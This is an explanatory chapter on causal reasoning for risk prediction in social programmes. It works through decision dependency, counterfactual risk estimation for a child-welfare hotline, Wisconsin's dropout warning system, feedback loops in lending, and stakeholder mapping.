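Most social programmes aim to change the outcome that their models predict. For example, a county sends a social worker to a family to prevent harm to a child. In such a programme, "risk" can mean several things.

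### What a risk score might mean

Let Y be 1 if something bad happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be 1 if the agency intervened and 0 if it left the person alone. Since Y = 1 is now the bad outcome, the benefit of intervening is Y(0) − Y(1), the reverse of the order used for catalogue sales.

| Estimand | What it describes |
|---|---|
| E[Y \| X] | Risk under the decisions that the agency made in the past |
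| E[Y(0) \| X] | Risk if the agency does nothing |
| E[Y(0) − Y(1) \| X] | How much intervening reduces the risk |

A model trained on past records in the usual way estimates E[Y | X]. If p(X) is the share of people with details X whom the agency served, then

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] − p(X) × (average benefit among those served).

The recorded risk is too low wherever the agency often intervened and its help worked. Past decisions changed the outcomes that now serve as training data, a problem called *decision dependency*. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model that had learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Doctors were more likely to send patients with asthma to intensive care, and the better care there had lowered their risk.

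Take three invented groups of families, with 100 in each.

| Group | Risk if left alone | Risk with services | Share served | Recorded risk | Benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 90% | 13% | 30 |
| B | 20% | unknown | 0% | 20% | at most 20 |
| C | 50% | 48% | 50% | 49% | 2 |

Group A's recorded risk is 40 − 0.9 × 30 = 13 per cent, so a standard model ranks A below B, although A's families are in twice as much danger without help. If the county has 200 places and follows this ranking, it will serve C and B and drop A. The number of A's children who come to harm will then rise from 13 to 40. (Retraining on those new records would push A back up the list, which is one way such systems start to oscillate.)

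Ranking by E[Y(0) | X] would correct this mistake and put A above B. It would still rank C first, even though 100 places would prevent only two cases of harm there, compared with 30 in group A. In group B, where the risk is 20 per cent, 100 places could prevent at most 20 cases. The county has never served a family like those in B, so it has no data on how many cases the places would actually prevent.

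### Learning from the people left alone

The risk without intervention looks unobservable for anyone the agency helped. A team can nevertheless estimate it from the people whom the agency did not help, in two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, set out the three assumptions behind this.

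*Conditional ignorability*, which they call exchangeability, justifies the first equals sign. It requires that, among people with the same recorded details, the agency's choice of whom to help is unrelated to how those people would have fared without help. Suppose call workers can hear fear in a caller's voice, which no form records, and the ten families they did not help in group A were the safest ten, with a risk of 15 per cent. The estimate for the whole group is then 15 per cent instead of 40, and A drops below B again.

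No test on the records can reveal this. If a team assumes nothing about the 90 families who received services, it can conclude only that group A's risk without services lies between 1.5 and 91.5 per cent. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to narrow this range. If the missing factor is in the stored data but won't be available when the model is in use, the team can correct for it during training. If the factor isn't recorded anywhere, the team can assume a limit on how strongly it influenced decisions and calculate the resulting range.

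*Consistency* justifies the second equals sign. It means the recorded outcome of a person left alone is that person's own Y(0), whatever the agency did for others. It fails if help spreads, as when a tutored pupil explains the lesson to a friend. It also becomes doubtful when "left alone" covers several situations. If a church visits half the families the county turns away, the county's records show the risk with the church's help, and that risk will go up if the church stops.

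*Overlap* requires that people with every combination of details X had some chance of being left alone. If the county had served all of group A, the model would have to guess their risk from families unlike them. Coston and Mishler's team suggest removing such cases, since a decision that is practically certain doesn't need a score. Estimating the benefit also requires that some people of each kind received help, which rules out group B, and that ignorability holds for Y(1).

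### A child-welfare hotline

Coston, Mishler and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A worker decides whether to "screen in" each call for investigation. The researchers had over 1,000 features per call, including the allegations, the workers' own risk ratings, and the family's history with the courts and welfare services. They predicted whether someone would call about the family again within six months. Earlier work had predicted whether the authorities placed the child outside the home, but that outcome exists only for investigated families, so it cannot measure the risk a child would face without an investigation.

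They trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that workers had screened out. To compare them fairly, the team needed to know how each would perform on everyone if nobody had investigated. They used a *doubly robust* estimate, which for the average risk is

(1/n) Σ [ ŝ(Xᵢ) + (1 − Tᵢ)/(1 − p̂(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − ŝ(Xᵢ)) ].

Here ŝ is the predicted risk without intervention, and p̂ is the estimated chance that the agency intervenes. The calculation starts from the prediction for each person and adds a correction based on the errors among those left alone. Errors count for more when they involve people who were unlikely to be left alone. Suppose the model gives every family in group A a risk of 30 per cent, and four of the ten families left alone come to harm. The model predicted three, which is one too few. Each of these ten families represents ten in the group, so the correction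 is 10/100, which raises the estimate to the true 40 per cent. The method works as long as either ŝ or p̂ is right.

The model trained on all the calls scored better on the standard check, which compares predictions with recorded outcomes. A check on screened-out calls alone showed no difference between the models. By the doubly robust check, the model trained on screened-out calls did better and the other model underestimated risk. That check relies on the same three assumptions as the model that did better on it, so the result is not independent confirmation. The team therefore also simulated 100,000 cases in which they knew both potential outcomes. The wrong model again scored better on the standard check, and the doubly robust check came closest to the truth.

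Coston and colleagues also compared the scores with what social workers later did, expecting children whom the authorities had removed from home to have had the highest risk at the time of the call. The standard model, trained on all the calls, ranked a removed child above another investigated child only 48 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The other model did so 62 per cent of the time. If the county screened in the highest-scoring half of calls, about the share it screened in at the time, the standard model would miss nearly half of the removed children and the other model would miss 27 per cent.

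These figures are strong evidence against the standard model but weaker evidence for the alternative, since 62 per cent is a modest result and removal reflects social workers' judgement as well as danger. The target, future calls, is also an imperfect measure of harm. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues point out that people may call again when no child has come to harm, and that they are more likely to do so about poor families and families of colour. Correcting for past investigations gives a better estimate of future calls, but that estimate may still predict harm poorly.

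Decision dependency can also mislead a team that is trying to be fair. Coston and Mishler's team imagine a school where everyone who sees a tutor passes the exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because tutored boys pass. In the team's simulation, one group had received more help than the other, and the model's scores were equally good for both. Adjusting the scores to equalise the recorded error rates made the real ones unequal, adding to the disadvantage of the group that had received less help. Among people who would have had the bad outcome without help, the average shortfall in the score rose from 0.50 to 0.58 in the group that had received more help, and to 0.64 in the group that had received less.

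A team can look for these problems before it trains a model. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues propose that, for each candidate target, the team write down whether the outcome is recorded under every possible decision, and whether and how the decision changes the outcome. A repeat call is recorded whether or not the first call is investigated, and an investigation can prevent it. Loan default is recorded only for people who got a loan.

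### Is prediction ever enough?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that umbrella-like problems are common and that economists have neglected them. Their main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it makes little sense for someone who will die within the year. They used the records of 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010 under Medicare, the public insurance programme. They trained a model on two thirds of these patients to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them.

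About 4 per cent of all the patients died in that period, compared with 24 per cent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. The researchers simulated giving the riskiest group's operations to eligible people with average risk who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free 158 million dollars for people more likely to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to wait in pain, which mortality data don't measure.

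In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues reply that even this example needs causal knowledge. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that predict people's futures with machine learning and base decisions about them on the predictions. They report finding no such problem in which a team could choose the best intervention without causal modelling. The surgery model predicts death, not how much a patient would gain from surgery. Some survivors have severe complications, recovery times differ, and some patients would knowingly take the risk, but basing the decision on the model gives them no say. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by checking signs of likely benefit, such as doctor's visits for joint pain and injections into the joint, and found that these did not vary significantly with predicted mortality.

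That check is indirect, but it makes the example fairly convincing for the very riskiest patients, and Wang and colleagues concede that their objection is weaker if the proposal only concerns the riskiest 1 per cent. It seems more worrying that the model estimates E[Y | X, T = 1], because everyone in the training data had the surgery, but is then used to assign risks to people who did not have it. The simulation therefore also depends on ignorability. If surgeons had turned away some of these people because they looked frail, which insurance claims do not record, the replacement patients would die more often than the simulation predicts.

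Other examples in *Prediction Policy Problems* fit its own formula less well. One is finding the young people at highest risk so that a programme can target them. The programme exists to change what happens to them, so ∂Y/∂a is not zero. Another is a judge's decision to detain a defendant before trial. Detention affects Y, because a detained person can't commit a burglary. But its effect during that time is known in advance. Y(1) is close to zero, so the benefit is close to Y(0), and a good estimate of risk without detention is enough to rank defendants by crimes prevented. That ranking doesn't account for the harm to the defendant or for what happens later. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail amount can itself increase reoffending.

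The detention case suggests a more general condition. Ranking by risk gives the same order as ranking by benefit if the intervention removes the same fraction k of everyone's risk:

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] = k × E[Y(0) | X].

For crimes during detention, k is about 1. In the invented county it is 0.75 for group A and 0.04 for group C, so the rankings differ. A team that plans to rank people by risk can state this condition as a causal claim and ask the staff who deliver the service whether they believe it.

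### Do the people at highest risk gain the most?

People at higher risk often benefit more from an intervention, but not reliably. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined interventions in several domains and found that high-risk people benefited more on average in most of them, but benefits varied a lot in ways that risk did not explain. Choosing people by benefit gave substantially better results than choosing them by risk when the researchers simulated reliable estimates of benefit by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance. No real agency has that information. It has to predict benefit from people's recorded details, and with limited data the predictions may be too poor to justify switching from risk to benefit.

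Staff also have to use the estimates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers got access to a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it.

An agency may still have moral reasons to rank by risk. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) points out that many people consider it worthwhile to help those in great need even if others would gain more. Child-welfare services must respond whenever they have strong reason to suspect that a child is in danger, so they look for the riskiest cases. Ranking by benefit would abandon group C because the current services do little for it, but it might be better to look for services that work. A team that ranks by risk on moral grounds should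 say so, and not imply that it has found the people its programme helps most.

The surest way to learn who benefits is to allocate some places at random. Wang and colleagues recommend partial lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, because they doubt that anyone can predict success accurately enough to rank the candidates. A lottery also makes ignorability true by design among the people who enter it, so comparing winners with losers later gives an estimate of the benefit. However, some people with greater need lose out to others with less. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* treats this as an explicit trade-off, in which policymakers choose how much help for the neediest to give up for better knowledge.

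### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's experience shows that an accurate prediction may change little. In 2012 the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and school size, and labels each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The department recommends that schools help the high-risk pupils first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils.

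The predictions were good. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, against 83 per cent of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high. A randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate 80 per cent of the time. The ranking was less fair between groups. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 per cent, White pupils scored about 0.35 and others about 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White pupils first.

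To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*. The system turns a continuous score into a label at a fixed cutoff. Pupils just on either side of it are nearly identical, but only those on one side get the more urgent label, so a jump in graduation at the cutoff is the label's effect. Here it was:

| Change of label | Effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
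|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of nearly five points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. The design measures the effect of a label only for pupils near the cutoff, so it can't show how pupils with much lower scores fared or whether the system changed schools in other ways. About a third of districts did not regularly log in to see the scores, and the analysis excludes districts that did not log in at least once a year.

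Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere have also been disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 Midwestern schools that found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on grades or suspensions. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-guided advising raised graduation by 7 percentage points. Students in that trial got advice as well as a prediction, so the result is evidence for the whole programme, not for the prediction alone.

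Decision dependency may affect the Wisconsin system. The department trained its 2020–21 model on five groups of pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016, and three of them had already received warnings. If the warnings worked, the new model would underestimate the risk of pupils like those the schools had helped. Judging by the measured effects, the error near the cutoff is probably no more than a few points, far smaller than in Allegheny County.

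An effective warning makes its own prediction less accurate, because the school helps a pupil who was predicted to drop out, and the pupil graduates. Accuracy can therefore fall after launch because the warnings are working, and a model can stay accurate while causing harm. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, for example, those patients die sooner and the model looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this problem in a simple mathematical setting and concludes that hospitals should judge such models mainly by how treatment and patients' outcomes change.

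### When a score for each person is worth having

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes and local incomes. Among the 11 per cent of pupils ranked most at risk by each model, 61 per cent of those chosen using all the features graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those chosen using only school and district facts. The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If help adds five percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, it will do so in either group, since both graduation rates are well below 100 per cent. In the test set of about 40,000 pupils, that is roughly 220 extra graduates with either method.

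The conclusion depends on assuming that help raises nearly every pupil's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If help instead prevented 15 per cent of failures to graduate, targeting by individual score would produce about 257 extra graduates and targeting by school about 211. But the pupils chosen by school had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. The evaluation found no sign that the effect differed between groups of pupils, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

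School-level targeting has other advantages. It needs no personal data, parents can understand it, and it allows help that can't be given to one pupil alone, such as smaller classes. Its main drawback is that it can miss struggling pupils at good schools. About 10 per cent of pupils in the test set had less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating, according to the individual model, but their schools' results kept them out of the high-risk group.

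Wisconsin is also an unusually favourable case for targeting schools because its districts are so unequal. Five of its more than 500 schools account for a tenth of all its dropouts. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole units, such as schools, only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. However, *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) fitted a model of how risk is spread across neighbourhoods to data from a highly segregated city, and found that high-risk people were still dispersed widely enough for individual targeting to have considerable value. A team should therefore measure how concentrated the risk is in its own area before it collects details about everyone.

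It should also compare better predictions with more places. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) does so with the *prediction-access ratio*, which is the gain from an agency being able to screen slightly more people divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. If the ratio is below 1, slightly better prediction does more to reach the worst-off. The agency then has to weigh these gains against what each change costs. Delay can also do harm, because a tenant who is about to lose a home can't wait for a better forecast. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) studies when to allocate help as well as to whom.

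None of these comparisons helps if the intervention has no effect. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin already more or less knew which pupils needed help, and that the hard part was finding help that works.

For a county that screens calls about children, the causal part of a problem statement might read:

The target is another call about the family within six months. The county records this for every case, and an investigation can change it. The model is therefore trained only on families who were not investigated, and estimates the chance of another call if no one investigates. The estimate is valid only if the records contain everything that led call workers to investigate some families and not others. The county ranks families by risk because it has a duty to children in danger. It does not know whether the families at highest risk benefit most from its services.

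A call worker could challenge the claim about the records by naming something callers say that the form has no box for. A parent could ask what an investigation has done for families like theirs.

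## Drawing feedback and delay with the people affected

A decision about a person can change what the same system later decides about them. If a bank lends to someone who then defaults, the borrower's credit score falls, and the bank's model uses the lower score the next year. The difference Y(0) − Y(1) compares outcomes after one decision. A team whose system will make repeated decisions needs a causal model that includes the later ones. The team also needs help from people affected by such decisions, because they may know of consequences that the organisation never records.

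### The theories that teams act on

Martin and colleagues argue that the main risk in problem formulation comes from the causal theories of the managers, analysts and engineers who do it. Each draws on personal experience to explain what causes the problem. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) lists the decisions that rest on these theories: which factors matter, whom the product is for, who else it will affect, and whether machine learning is suitable at all.

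They describe the theories as implicit and incomplete. Nobody writes them down, so nobody can test or improve them, and teams choose variables because data for them exist. Nobody sees the whole of a social problem, and people are bad at tracking feedback and delay in their heads. The engineer Jay Forrester saw this in the 1950s, when he studied supply chains in which stocks and orders kept rising and falling. The managers were causing the swings because they did not allow for the effects of their earlier decisions.

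Forrester's method, *system dynamics*, uses diagrams and computer simulation to study feedback. When he applied it to cities, critics objected that his model reflected his own circle's assumptions and neglected those of the people who lived there. Modellers responded by building models with groups of participants. *Community based system dynamics*, which Martin and colleagues recommend, also teaches participants to build and use models themselves, rather than only supply information for someone else's. However, a precise model of a marginalised group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit that group.

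Martin and colleagues think equal participation by Black patients would probably have stopped the hospital software from using cost as a stand-in for need. This is plausible but untested. A patient who had struggled to get an appointment could have added the missing causal arrow from access to care. So could a health economist, which suggests that knowledge was only part of the problem, because someone also had to ask for it and be willing to change the prediction target.

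### Drawing the loops

Facilitators lead participants through scripted activities that build on each other. *Structures and systems that promote nutrition security and climate adaptation* describes a project that did this for Puerto Rico's food system. The work often begins with a *reference mode*, a graph over time showing the trend people hope for and the one they fear. For lending, Martin and colleagues ask whether the graph should track credit scores or financial well-being, and whether rising scores would be good news if fewer people could borrow.

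Participants then draw a *causal loop diagram*, in which every arrow has a sign. A plus means that two variables move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus means that they move in opposite directions. The lending example has two loops:

credit score →(+) loans received →(+) borrowers →(+) payments made →(+) credit score

credit score →(+) loans received →(+) borrowers →(+) defaults →(−) credit score

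The upper loop is *reinforcing*. Higher scores lead to more loans, more payments and still higher scores, while lower scores lead to fewer loans, fewer payments and still lower scores. The lower loop is *balancing*, because more borrowing leads to more defaults, which lower scores and so reduce borrowing. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs. Calling a loop balancing does not imply approval of it. This one limits defaults by shutting out people who have defaulted.

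Two short strokes across an arrow mark a delay, such as the time before repayments raise a score. Participants should include variables nobody has measured, since leaving one out amounts to assuming its effect is zero. A former borrower might add that people go to payday lenders when banks refuse them.

Signs alone can't show which loop is stronger. The lending diagram looks the same for a group whose scores will rise and for one whose scores will fall.

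### Adding quantities

A *stock-and-flow diagram* supplies the missing quantities. A stock is something that accumulates, such as the number of borrowers, and flows fill or drain it. Write O for borrowers, r for new loans a year, p for loans paid off and f for defaults. Then

O(t) = O(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) ds.

Martin and colleagues set p = O × x / y, where x is the probability of repayment and y is the average length of a loan. Suppose defaults follow the same pattern, f = O × (1 − x) / y. With 1,000 borrowers, 300 new loans a year, five-year loans and a repayment probability of 0.6, 120 people pay off their loans in the first year and 80 default, leaving 1,100 borrowers.

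Martin and colleagues simulated a lender either halving the credit score needed for a loan or giving people with low scores longer to repay. Each simulation covered 20 years, and the policy began in year 10. The lender's profits rose by almost the same amount under both policies. They then followed two groups that each started with an average score of 550 but had repayment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The gap between the groups widened under the lower threshold, while both groups' scores improved under longer loans.

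The simulation is a good reason to look beyond profit, but it is weak evidence about the policies themselves. Scores under the lower threshold were barely distinguishable from scores with no policy change, so the threshold can't have caused much of the widening. Repayment probabilities also stay fixed however long a loan lasts, although a longer loan gives the borrower more time to lose a job.

Delay complicates the result further. In the example with 1,000 borrowers, doubling the loan term to ten years cuts first-year defaults from 80 to 40. After ten years, defaults would be about 90 a year with the longer loans and 115 with the shorter ones. But borrowers with longer loans stay longer and accumulate, and defaults eventually reach 300 × 0.4 = 120 a year with either term. An evaluation that stopped at ten years would count some postponed defaults as prevented.

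The diagram also has a boundary, which modellers draw as clouds. Here, people who default pass into a cloud and have no further effect, so a debt adviser might well want to move the boundary.

### When a loan lowers a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a simpler model with a single round of lending. In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points for repaying and loses 150 for defaulting. If ρ is the probability of repayment, the expected change is

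Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150,

which is zero when ρ is two thirds. Below that, a loan lowers the borrower's expected score. The bank has a break-even point of its own. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits on average only when ρ is above 0.8. Banks generally have more to lose from a default than borrowers do in this model, so a bank that maximises profit stops lending well before its loans pull down a group's average.

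A rule intended to help a disadvantaged group can push the bank past that point. *Demographic parity*, for example, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. In an invented group of 100 people, 20 have a repayment probability of 0.9, 30 have 0.7 and 50 have 0.5. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay. The last column shows its profit, where one unit is what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

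| Loans to the group | Change in its average score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 50 | +12.75 | −5 |
| 90 | −2.25 | −65 |

Without a parity rule, the bank makes 20 loans to this group. If the other group is much larger and the bank profitably lends to 90 per cent of it, parity can lead the bank to make 90 loans to this group, which lowers the group's average score. The group would do best with 50 loans. Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the group's gain, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit.

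They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the average score of Black people in the simulation. *Equal opportunity*, which requires equal lending rates among those who would repay, did about as well for them as profit maximisation. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule lowered their average score.

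A fairness rule that increases lending is more likely to help a group if the bank underestimates how often the group repays and so lends it too little, which means this is not a general argument against fairness rules. For example, suppose the bank estimates an applicant's probability of repaying at 0.6 when it is really 0.75. The bank expects a loan to harm the applicant, but the applicant would gain 19 points from it on average.

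Refusing a loan may also harm the applicant. Liu and colleagues assume that refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average, and they show how to relax the assumption. If refused applicants turned to more expensive credit and lost 20 points on average, a loan would be the better option whenever 225ρ − 150 is greater than −20, which lowers the threshold for ρ from 0.67 to 0.58. Refused applicants know what happened to them afterwards, but the bank may have no record of it.

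In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) built a training algorithm that accounts for such later effects. They proved that the probability of it returning a model with an unfair delayed impact is no higher than a limit the user sets. Someone still has to decide which later outcome counts and what would be unfair.

### Several rounds of lending

Repeating the calculation brings back the feedback loops. Suppose two groups of 100 people all start with a score of 600, and the bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 550. Members of group A repay with probability 0.8 and members of group B with probability 0.6. As before, scores rise by 75 after a repayment and fall by 150 after a default.

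| Rounds completed | A: can still borrow | A: average score | B: can still borrow | B: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 600 | 100 | 600 |
| 1 | 80 | 630 | 60 | 585 |
| 2 | 64 | 654 | 36 | 576 |
| 3 | 64 | 673 | 36 | 571 |

Group B's average score falls by 15 points, then 9, then 5. The decline slows because of the balancing loop, in which people who default in the first round drop to 450 and can't borrow again, so they can't default again. A bank that watched only the average might think the group's position was stabilizing, when 64 of its 100 members had lost access to credit. In this model they never get it back, since only a loan can change a score.

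The timing of a default also matters for individuals. A person who defaults in the first round can never borrow again, while someone who repays twice and then defaults is back at 600 and can still borrow.

Liu and colleagues deliberately stopped at one round because they thought economic conditions might matter more than lending decisions over longer periods. A team can therefore use a run like this one to check what a diagram implies, but it is a poor forecast. WhyNot, a simulation package, includes code for the lending model with the same score changes, so a team can try other thresholds.

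### What each kind of diagram can test

Causal graphs of the kind drawn for CarCorp normally contain no loops, because a variable can't be its own cause. A team can still represent feedback by giving each year its own variables, so that this year's score affects this year's loan, and repayment affects next year's score. Avoiding loops is worth the extra work because the resulting graph has implications that the team can test against data.

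In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) use such graphs in a four-step workflow to specify what data and model a project needs.

1. The team identifies individual causal mechanisms from the project's goals and from what experts already know.
2. It adds each mechanism to the graph, including any variables that nobody can observe.
3. It looks for paths that would create a misleading correlation, such as a common cause of two variables, and works out which variables it must record to block them. The same analysis shows which variables should be unrelated if the graph is right.
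4. It checks that the graph has no cycles and that it can actually observe the variables it needs.

Two Siemens engineers and two academic researchers drew a causal graph in three workshops in 2022 for a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors. A broken fan blade makes a motor vibrate and can also reduce cooling, but other mechanical faults cause vibration alone. The graph therefore led to a requirement that the training data include vibration without a cooling fault. It also implied that vibration should be unrelated to the surrounding temperature, so if the two are later correlated in the device's data, an assumption has failed. Heyn and colleagues did not test whether a detector specified this way works better than another, and they describe how to decide when a graph includes enough as an unsolved problem.

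The same kind of check applies to lending. The theory in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* assumes that the credit score contains everything relevant to repayment, so people with equal scores should repay at equal rates regardless of group. In the 2003 data, repayment rates at equal scores differed by group, and Liu and colleagues used separate repayment curves for Black and White people in the simulations. They note that the score may measure the two groups differently, the same fault Obermeyer's team found in the hospital software.

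A loop diagram doesn't usually yield tests like these. Once a team adds quantities, it can compare the simulated past with the real one, but quite different structures can reproduce the same trend, especially if the modeller can adjust the parameters. Passing an independence test doesn't prove a causal graph right either, because rival graphs may imply the same independence. It makes sense to use loop diagrams to work out with borrowers what belongs in the model and what might happen over time, and causal graphs to check the arrows for which data exist.

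### Evidence from AI projects

There is very little evidence that drawing causal models with affected people improves AI systems. Both papers by Martin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented lender, and the applications they cite come from fields such as maternal health, food supply and alcohol abuse. Even outside AI, system dynamics can take a lot of time and money and produce models that nobody can act on, as *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems* cautions.

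*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial. It studied software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The software applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. Six people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations marked up maps of who controls the system and what information flows back to the people who control it. The maps show feedback but are not signed loop diagrams.

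Participants added things missing from the city's public register of algorithms, such as other routes for complaints, and asked what the software's incident reports contained. The researchers, who could read the city's internal assessment, found that it gave no figures for errors because the city considered errors too marginal to count. They concluded that the city might be handling complaints one at a time, so nobody would notice a pattern and correct the software. A loop diagram would show this as a missing arrow from complaints to corrections.

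Staff from the ombudsman's office found the exercise less useful and added the least. One remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. No benefit claimants took part. De Troya and colleagues drew the first map themselves for participants to mark up, and some of their findings came from documents. They did not do a separate safety analysis without participants for comparison. Outsiders can evidently find gaps in an official description, but nobody has shown that claimants are better off as a result.

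Language models might reduce the work by drafting diagrams from what people say. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, tested seven models. When plain sentences described causal links between made-up nouns, the models drew the right diagram in 83 to 100 per cent of 24 tests. When the text described a real situation and the diagram had to include the links that experts consider essential, no model passed more than one of three tests. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran the same set of tests on a wider range of models, and some passed two of the three. Three tests are too few for a firm conclusion, and newer models may do better.

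Leitch also found that models tend to add links. In tests that limited a diagram's size, models run by AI companies invented extra links 33 per cent of the time. In a workshop, a plausible link that nobody proposed could easily be mistaken for the group's own view. Metcalf and Schoenberg have no tests for bias yet, though they are considering whether a tool can express alternative perspectives. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) sensibly proposes that researchers and stakeholders check the language model's output at each step, from the first description of a problem to a working simulation.

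### Wrong arrows, and arrows from race

Loftus and Kusner recommended causal models for fairness work, but Loftus accepts that these models require more assumptions than ordinary predictive models and can be wrong. Participants can also agree to draw an arrow for an effect that doesn't exist. But a team that avoids causal models still makes causal assumptions. The designers of the hospital software made one when they chose cost as the target, and patients could not dispute it because nobody had written it down.

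This is a good reply for assumptions that a project relies on anyway, but it doesn't justify every extra arrow. A simulation built on twenty guesses can also look much more certain than the guesses themselves. The team should vary the doubtful guesses and report which conclusions change, as the break-even point for lending did once refusal had a cost.

Race and sex raise a different difficulty. Some methods put a person's sex in a causal graph and ask what would have happened had it been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, object that an arrow in such a graph implies that one could change a person's sex without altering the other mechanisms. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex, such as the social expectations attached to being a woman, are part of what the category is, so changing the category while holding them fixed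 would have no definite meaning.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, likewise argue that social categories often can't be manipulated as these methods require. Smart also co-wrote both papers by Martin and colleagues, who leave open how to represent race and gender in their diagrams and hope that working with communities will help.

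Liu and colleagues avoid much of the problem by modelling only how a decision affects a later outcome. They compare results between groups without claiming that race causes anything. Obermeyer's comparison of patients with equal scores doesn't require that claim either. Other researchers change what a decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application. This experiment is well defined, but a name carries many associations, and the result shows how employers respond to all of them together.

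These replies don't justify a method that has to calculate the score someone would have received as a member of another race, but a problem statement rarely needs that calculation. In the hospital's graph, the arrow from race to access can be replaced with arrows from things somebody could change, such as the distance to a clinic, an unpaid day off work or the choice of doctor. The trial that randomly assigned Black men to a Black or a non-Black doctor took this approach, varying the doctor rather than the patient's race.

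## Identifying whose interests are affected

CarCorp considered the dealers who bought its leads but overlooked the applicants. A team can guard against such omissions by using the causal graph to list the system's *stakeholders*, the people whose interests it affects.

1. Follow each arrow and ask who bears the change, who supplies the data, who is missing from the data, and who pays for each kind of error.
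2. Write each answer down as a role, such as "applicant with a housing voucher", and note whether people in that role use the system or are only affected by it.
3. Record how much power each role has over the project and, separately, how much it stands to lose.
4. Name someone who can speak for each role that has no part in the design.
5. Give a reason for every role that the team sets aside, and go through the steps again whenever the target variable changes.

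A lawsuit over the screening of tenants in Massachusetts is public in enough detail to try this out.

### A score that left out the voucher

SafeRent Solutions sells background reports on rental applicants to American landlords. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, federal judge Kelley (2023) set out how the company's SafeRent Score worked, according to the tenants who sued. The score runs from 200 to 800 and is supposed to measure how well someone will keep to a lease. SafeRent calculates it from records including credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. The landlord chooses a minimum score and gets back a recommendation to accept or decline. Landlords can't change the algorithm, and they don't know how much each record counts.

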